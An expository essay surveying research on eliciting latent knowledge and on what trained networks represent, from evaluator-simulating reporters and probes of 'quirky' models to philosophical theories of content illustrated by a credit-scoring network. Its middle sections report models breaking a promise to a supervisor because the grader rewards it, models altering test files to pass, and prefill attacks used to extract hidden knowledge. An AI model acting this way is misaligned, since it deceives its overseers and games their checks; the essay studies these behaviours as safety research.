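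Christiano and colleagues then tried to improve the labels. Someone could secretly tamper with the camera and label the result, which would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker. But it would not expose a reporter that imitates an onlooker thorough enough to check all 100 software faults the tamperer might have used. AI assistants could teach people to recognise more faults, but a predictor might learn about the world faster than anyone could explain it to them. In the worst case, the predictor's model of the world would contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond, and people wouldn't know which label to give.

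The researchers rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, so these arguments show that the simulator is possible but not that it is likely.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal, given an honourable mention, that starts from two possible worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The videos are identical, so a simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, and developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. The lymphoma patient's two worlds were indistinguishable because the film and the label were all anyone had. Here developers also have the predictor's internal state, which can differ between the worlds. But a reporter that got both worlds the wrong way round would also give different answers, so the difference alone would not establish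 that its answers were true.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about systems that earn a reward whenever an evaluator believes their answer. The paper calls an answer *honest* if the system itself considers it the most probable.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator.
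2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally successful systems may produce a simulator.

The first theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. If the evaluator is wrong about 5% of questions, an honest system that knows every answer is rewarded on 95% of them, while a system that simulates the evaluator is rewarded on all of them, so the honest system is not optimal. Real training often does not reach this optimum. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large models picked up many but not all of their teachers' mistakes.

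Under the second theorem, training *may* produce a simulator even with perfect feedback, so behaviour alone can't guarantee that a model isn't one. But gradient descent tends to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, as it did when networks learned regular patterns before irregular mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of model training tends to produce.

### What Bob would answer

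In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give systematically wrong answers in one context. They *finetuned* (further trained) eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, Bob's rule counts a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so the label for "23 + 45 = 78" is true and the label for "23 + 45 = 68" is false.

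The researchers then used probes to look for the correct answers inside the models. A *probe* is a simple classifier whose inputs are a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer when the model itself gave Bob's.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a false one (0.5 is chance). The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, probes were trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and the best method scored 0.79. Probes that reproduced Bob's answers scored 0.53 and probes of Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best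 method recovered about three quarters of the difference.

These models had learned both the thing labelled and the labeller, and the name in the prompt determined which one they reported. This supports Christiano's picture of one world-model with two ways of answering. But the training made this outcome likely, since the models could do well on Alice's examples only if they could still work out the correct answers.

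The reporter's problem also arose on a small scale with the probes. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In the later layers, some probes learned to detect the coming answer and so repeated Bob's mistakes. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions for one of the models, the average recovery across probing methods fell from 63% to 41%.

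Later experiments used models that hid other kinds of information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), one model's replies were consistent with the user being female, but when asked, it denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods in that paper were *prefill attacks*, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method that searches a model's internal features, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

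In experiments like these, researchers can check their findings against a secret they planted or an answer they already have. If a probe's output matches Bob's answers, they can see that it has failed and try another layer. They couldn't do this if a diamond had been stolen in a way that fooled everyone, because nobody would know the right answer.

### When every answer is wrong

Alice's examples kept the correct answers in use. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained without any such examples. They sorted wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical, and finetuned the language model Qwen3.6-27B only on these wrong answers.

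After training, the model wrote answers about as wrong as the ones it had trained on. But when given a wrong answer and the correct one, it still assigned the correct one a higher probability. The result from a truthfulness probe was less clear, because the more wrong the training answers were, the worse the probe became at telling answers of that kind from true ones.

The model seems to have learned to write such answers more than to accept them. But the two measures of its belief give different results, and deciding which to trust requires a theory of what a model represents.

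Training also affected the model's answers to unrelated questions, which the researchers checked for harmful and otherwise misaligned behaviour. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of these answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. The model's activations shifted most towards patterns associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (ruthless scheming). This may be because the model learned less about mathematics than about the sort of author who would write such solutions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead suggest that the misalignment comes from the conflict between the model's answers and what it still represents as true. Their results don't clearly separate these explanations, because a dishonest author also states things they don't believe.

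### Learning whom to believe

A model that infers where its training text came from could give more weight to reliable sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether language models do this, using invented aliases for famous people.

1. The model trained on questions and answers about each alias, such as what "xyz" did (answer: queen). It also trained on definitions, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
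2. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions.
3. The researchers asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the new definition had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first round of training. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In a version where the tags were mostly reliable, the model could rely more on a false definition with the more reliable tag than on a true one with the less reliable tag.

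So models can learn about sources, and this can help them learn the truth. But "reliable" here means that a source's claims match the rest of the training data. If the answers had all contained the same falsehood, a source that repeated it would presumably have gained the same advantage. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and this remains unexplained.

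Explaining why an answer is wrong can also change what a model learns from it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single instruction to the training data that asked for the unwanted behaviour reduced that behaviour when the instruction was later absent. In effect, the instruction explains that the bad answers were given because someone asked for them.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches a simpler mechanism. Suppose that 60% of the training answers are wrong. Before training, the model is wrong 5% of the time, or 50% of the time if told to answer wrongly. To match the data, training has to raise the error rate by 55 percentage points without that instruction, but by only 10 with it. If the whole increase carries over to questions asked without the instruction, the model trained with it will be wrong on 15% of them instead of 60%. On this account,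 the instruction works because it leaves less for training to change, and the model doesn't need to work out why the answers are wrong.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same false claim, using 12 facts from recent news. For the first dataset, they told a model to answer as if the claim were true and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to the model a coherent world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so only the resulting answers could influence the new model. The second dataset led to less misaligned behaviour for 11 of the 12 facts.

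It also made most of the models represent the false claim as more true than the real fact, according to the probe. The models that behaved better on unrelated questions were therefore generally the ones that represented the fact less accurately, so good behaviour on such questions is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a fact correctly. The two datasets also differed in wording, so belief is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

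### What the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, the labeller is a *grader*, usually a program that scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to do what developers intend or what the grader rewards. (A model can also learn neither, like a 2018 pneumonia classifier the paper cites, which had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.) The first two possibilities look the same when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

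They finetuned the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code, f, and that another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a model writes in style f, with G for the grader and D for the other authority, the measure is

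R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f).

A positive result means the grader has more influence. Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model that optimizes for pleasing users might treat the grader's taste as evidence of theirs.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified the right authority, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

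They then applied it to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over every other authority grew during the run, while the differences among the others changed little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

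| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. At the late stage, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what the documents said about the grader. In one example, the model recalled in its written reasoning that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and chose to break the promise. The model had evidently learned what both leadership and the grader wanted, so ignorance does not explain why it sided with the grader.

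Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models in a way that led them to pass coding tests by altering the test files. On short programming tasks, the grader's average advantage rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

Because the measure is relative, it is not certain what changed during the o3 run. The grader's advantage would also grow if the model gave less weight to users, leadership and the law alike at later stages, and this would fit the small differences observed among those three. Højmark and colleagues also stress that they studied only one run, mostly on short tasks, and that training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. At the early stage, training on either set of documents made broken promises much less common, perhaps because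 so much of the text was about honesty.

The late model's behaviour, like that of Christiano's simulator, depends on a prediction of how someone will judge the result. But the tests examined which wishes the model follows, not whether it would give a false answer to a factual question because the grader believed it. To test that, researchers could use the same kind of documents to convince the model that the grader holds a false belief, such as that a harmless mushroom is poisonous. They could then ask the early and late versions about the mushroom.

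## What a trained model represents

Suppose the late version of o3 called a harmless mushroom poisonous because it had learned that the grader thinks so. The answer could be a false statement about the mushroom or a correct prediction of the grader's verdict, depending on what it is about. Philosophers call what a statement or mental state is about its *content*. When discussing the content of AI outputs, they have mostly considered simpler systems, such as programs that rate borrowers.

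### A borrower who changes banks

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a credit-scoring network called SmartCredit. In one chapter it learns from the scores of human assessors, and in another from records of who defaulted. They also consider what the network's output would mean if the records mislabelled some borrowers.

Suppose a lender has a file of 10,000 past loans, 1,000 of them recorded as defaults. In 800 of those cases, the borrower stopped paying. The other 200 borrowers repaid in full, but each had a payment arrive late because they changed banks during the loan, and the record-keeping program entered a default. A network trained on this file learns to rate people who often change banks as "high risk", which is treated here as a prediction of default.

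Lucie changes banks every year and always repays. The network's output for Lucie is "high risk". If the output is about defaults, it is wrong. If it is about recorded defaults, it is probably right, because the program will probably record a default for her even though she repays. If it isn't about anything, it is neither right nor wrong, although the lender may still make a mistake by refusing her the loan.

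### Meaning that depends on the outside world

*Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on relations to things outside the speaker or system. In a 1975 example, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there could have had the same sensations and beliefs as people on Earth, but their word "water" would still have referred to a different liquid, because that was the liquid in their lakes. Saul Kripke argued similarly that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him, even if a speaker's beliefs about him are false.

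Cappelen and Dever think such theories suit AI systems, since a network might have content without anything like human beliefs. The theories need some adjustment, because philosophers designed them for people. For example, a theory might assign words the meanings that would give the speaker the most knowledge. A network may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever suggest considering the knowledge of the people who use its output instead.

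For SmartCredit, the obvious outside relation is to the borrowers in the training data. If people introduce the word "gold" by pointing at a heap of nuggets, the word refers to gold even if a few nuggets are pyrite. In the same way, the 800 real defaulters could make "high risk" refer to default despite the other 200 borrowers, in which case the network would be wrong about Lucie.

But the 1,000 borrowers, unlike the nuggets, also each have a record marked "default". The causal chain leads back from the network to the record and then, usually, to a missed payment. Externalism alone does not determine how far back to look for what the network represents. One reason to go back to the missed payments is that they explain most of the records. That reason would disappear if 800 of the 1,000 recorded defaults were paperwork errors, and it is hard to say what proportion of errors would make it too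 weak.

### Could the output be mere evidence?

Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that such outputs are just evidence and have no content. Tree rings, for example, indicate a tree's age but don't make a claim about it. In a review of *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant says the book's essential premise is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human statements. The objection challenges this premise, because a sceptic can reply that the outputs seem to have those contents only because somebody attached the English words "high risk" to a number.

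The book's contrast between a detector of defaults and a detector of costly defaults suggests that we can't count a network's errors without knowing what its output is supposed to report. Suppose that of every 100 borrowers the network flags, 60 default and 45 of these cost the lender a lot of money. A flag is then evidence of both a default and a costly default. If a flagged borrower misses only a final payment of $50, the flag is correct if the network is a detector of defaults, but a false alarm if it is a detector of costly defaults. The correlations don't determine whether the network made an error.

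The sceptic can say that the lender's purpose sets the standard for a credit scorer's output, and that the scorer can be wrong without having beliefs, just as a thermometer can. This seems right for such a simple system. But an externalist can accept it too, because the lender's purpose is one of the outside relations on which content could depend. There is then little difference between saying that the output has content because of the lender and saying that only the lender has a standard for it.

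### Categories that have no name

The network's category might not match any human one. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a town where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it, but no human word or description covers all three.

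SmartCredit could have such a category on a smaller scale. It might group Lucie with other people whose paperwork tends to go wrong, whether or not they repay.

An AI system's outputs could also get their content from something unfamiliar. Cappelen and Dever give the example of GPT-3, an early language model trained largely on web pages from the Common Crawl archive. They suggest that the meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend on how the archive extracts and stores text.

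This freedom invites the objection that if AI systems can have content in unfamiliar ways, it is not obvious why rocks can't. They illustrate it with a conversation in which Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth replies that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, so nothing could give it that meaning. Alex answers that rocks are different, and that a cluster of quartz crystals in the upper left gives this one its meaning.

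Cappelen and Dever reply by comparing content to recessions. A society without money or banks could have a recession if its barter slowed down, but not because everyone needed a haircut, since a recession is a slowdown in economic activity. Similarly, if content consists of conditions under which something is true, whatever produces it must explain why those conditions and no others apply, and quartz crystals can't explain that.

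The reply excludes the rock, but it depends on knowing what content is. Cappelen and Dever admit that the reply fails if the content is too unfamiliar. In that case, they would ask what purpose content serves, for example in judging whether an action was reasonable, and whether anything in the AI system serves a similar purpose.

Unfamiliar categories also make it too easy to excuse mistakes. If "high risk" just means "the sort of person this network flags", the network can never be wrong about anyone. A theory of content has to allow for error, so the content of an output can't just be whatever causes it. The lender also needs an answer to the question it asked. Cappelen and Dever note that credit scorers are useful only if their outputs have the contents that people intend.

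### What training selects for

Another kind of theory, *teleosemantics*, explains error in terms of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A diseased heart still has this function, even if it pumps badly. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers apply this idea to representation. Roughly, a state represents whatever evolution, learning or design selected it to track, and it misrepresents when it fails to track that.

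A well-known difficulty concerns frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things that in their natural surroundings are mostly insects. On Millikan's version of the theory, the state that triggers the snap represents food, because only food helped the frog's ancestors survive. Karen Neander's version holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. If someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog, the state is wrong on Millikan's version and right on Neander's.

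When a lender trains a network to predict defaults, borrowers' actual payments can affect training only through the recorded labels, so training selects for matching the records. But human-made objects usually get their functions from their makers' purposes. A clock that runs slow is still supposed to tell the time, and by the same reasoning the network's function would be to predict actual defaults, even if some of the records are wrong.

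So the theory gives at least two answers about Lucie. If training determines the network's function, the output is about recorded defaults and is probably right, but if the lender's purpose determines it, the output is about defaults and is wrong. There may be a third answer, because the lender will keep the network only if it saves money, which selects for avoiding costly defaults.

A defender of the theory could say that one of these functions serves the other. The lender uses the records because defaults cause most of them, so matching the records is a means of predicting defaults. Similarly, a nurse copies thermometer readings onto a chart to track a patient's temperature. If the thermometer is broken, the nurse can copy the reading correctly and the chart will still be wrong about the patient. This describes SmartCredit well, but the network still has two functions, and the description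 does not determine which one gives the output its content.

Cappelen and Dever apply a functional theory to a different part of the problem, *predication*, which means applying a category to something. They ask what makes SmartCredit's output a claim that Lucie is high risk rather than just a name next to a category. They too have to consider whose purpose counts.

### Networks as toy models

Philosophers of science also ask whether a trained network as a whole represents its subject, the way an economist's model might represent how people come to default on debts.

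Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares networks to *toy models*, which are extremely simple and leave out or distort most of reality. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are of the same kind. Even a weak preference for similar neighbours produces a segregated board. Unlike in any real city, moving costs nothing in the model and there is no institutional racism.

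Sullivan follows James Nguyen's view that a toy model can represent cities if people have a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about cities. The key usually weakens the claim. In the model, segregation is inevitable, but the claim about cities is only that the preferences it models make them susceptible to segregation. The model doesn't have to resemble its subject. A photograph with inverted colours provides the same information about a face as the original if the viewer knows how to convert it.

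For a network that detects skin cancer, an interpretability method first identifies the features that contributed most to the network's decision. The key then translates this result into a claim about skin, for example that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma. Scientists need other evidence to show that these differences do indicate melanoma. Sullivan acknowledges that the right key may be unknown.

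An interpretability method applied to SmartCredit would presumably pick out bank changes as an important feature. One key would translate this finding into "people who often change banks may be less likely to repay", and another into "people who often change banks may be more likely to have a default on record". Only the second claim is true in the example. But the network also learned from the 800 real defaults, so other facts about the network could translate into true claims about repayment. It can therefore represent both repayment and record-keeping, so someone has to choose the subject before looking for a key.

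Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also concludes that networks represent their subjects the way highly idealised models do. Duede's main point is that "representation" has two meanings. In the *functional* sense, a pattern of activity inside a network is a representation if it helps the network do its task. In the *relational* sense, a model represents something in the world if it stands for that thing, for instance by resembling or denoting it. Networks obviously contain representations in the functional sense, but Duede warns against inferring that these patterns also stand for parts of the world.

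Duede argues that a network does represent in the relational sense, because people take the numbers that go into it and come out of it to denote things such as heights and weights. The open question is how much detail it represents. In a linear regression,

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε,

nearly every term has a meaning. If x₁ is a borrower's debt, β₁ is the change in predicted risk for each extra unit of debt. Duede finds no good reason to think that the units inside a network have meanings of this kind. Changing one weight can change what many other units contribute, and retraining the same network can give all of them different roles.

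One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy it takes to form a material. Its developers found that an early layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this assumes the groupings stand for chemical facts, which is what it is supposed to prove. The groupings are surely some evidence that the network uses chemically important similarities, but they don't show that each later layer contains a more advanced piece of chemistry.

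Duede's account doesn't determine what SmartCredit is about either. It describes training as an attempt to approximate the true function that generated the data. In the lender's file, that function includes the program's mistake about people who change banks. But the lender takes the output to denote default, which is a different function of the same inputs.

### When a network isn't a representation

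In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that generic networks do not represent their subjects, at least on any demanding account of representation. A generic network is a standard design that people apply to a problem with little regard for what they already know about it.

The argument depends on how scientists learn from models. In *surrogative inference*, they reason about a model in order to draw conclusions about the world. On one account, by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, a model represents something only if scientists are entitled to such conclusions, which involves five requirements:

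- They can derive a conclusion from the model.
- They can interpret its parts in light of what they know about the subject.
- The model, so interpreted, can answer their question.
- They have sound ways of measuring its variables.
- No known facts undermine the conclusion.

Kieval finds that generic networks generally fail the second requirement. The lender reads off a prediction without reasoning about parts of SmartCredit that stand for debt or income. Kieval agrees with Sullivan that developers make idealising assumptions, but argues that these aren't enough if nobody connects parts of the network to parts of the world. Probes don't supply this connection, because they mainly explain the network rather than its subject.

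A more permissive account could count any inference from one thing to another as representation. Kieval thinks Mauricio Suárez's theory might allow this, but worries that representation would then become trivial. That seems a fair worry, since a lender could also draw inferences about borrowers from a coin that happened to land the right way.

According to Kieval, a network can qualify as a representation of its subject if its designers built knowledge of that subject into it. For example, the designers of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance via a third. Three amino acids can't be 3, 4 and 10 ångströms apart, because 10 is more than 3 + 4. Such constraints give scientists some reason to expect that the network has learned real features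 of proteins, even if they can't interpret its parts.

This suggests that constraints, as well as labels, can connect a network to its subject. If the training data contained distances of 3, 4 and 10, the geometric constraint would be evidence against them. Nobody has a theory of loan default as reliable as geometry. SmartCredit's designers could give it separate components for ability to pay and for record-keeping, and let bank changes affect only the second, but they would already have to know about the program's mistake.

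### Two firms with the same network

Suppose an auditing firm copies SmartCredit exactly and uses the copy to predict which loans the program will record as defaults. The lender still uses the original to predict who will stop paying. Both networks have the same weights and give the same output for Lucie. The table shows what that output is about under different views of what determines its content.

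| What determines the content | Lender's network | Auditor's network |
|---|---|---|
| The events behind most of the training labels | Default | Default |
| What training selected for | Recorded default | Recorded default |
| The purpose for which people use it | Default | Recorded default |

Wherever the table says "default", the output is wrong about Lucie. Sullivan's and Duede's accounts fit the last row best, since both depend on how people interpret the network. Kieval accepts that networks produce predictions with definite content, and could therefore also agree with the last row while denying that either network represents how borrowers behave.

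No test of the networks alone could show that the last row is right, because the two networks are identical. The lender could still learn a lot about them by varying only the number of bank changes on an application to see whether the output changes, or by using a probe to look for separate internal states that track ability to pay and paperwork problems. If it found both states, it would know that the network distinguishes the two properties, but not which of them "high risk" is supposed to indicate. The results would be consistent with both an accurate detector of recorded defaults and an inaccurate detector of defaults.

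The best evidence for deciding between the rows may be how people respond when the output and the world disagree. Cappelen and Dever point out that externalism is true of human languages partly because of how people behave. For example, people accept correction from experts about what their words refer to, and the case for externalism would be weaker if they didn't. People's behavior could matter in the same way for SmartCredit. If Lucie repays and the lender counts the output as an error, that is evidence that the lender judges the output by whether she actually defaults. If the auditor counts the same output as a success because the program recorded a default, the auditor judges it by the record.

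This evidence is about the firms, so someone who thinks content must come from the network's own history can reject it. That position would be harder to defend if the lender corrected the 200 records and retrained the network. The labels would then reflect real defaults, training would select for matching those defaults, and the lender would use the output to predict them. The answer for the lender's network would be the same in all three rows, and if the network still rated Lucie "high risk", that rating would be wrong on any of them.
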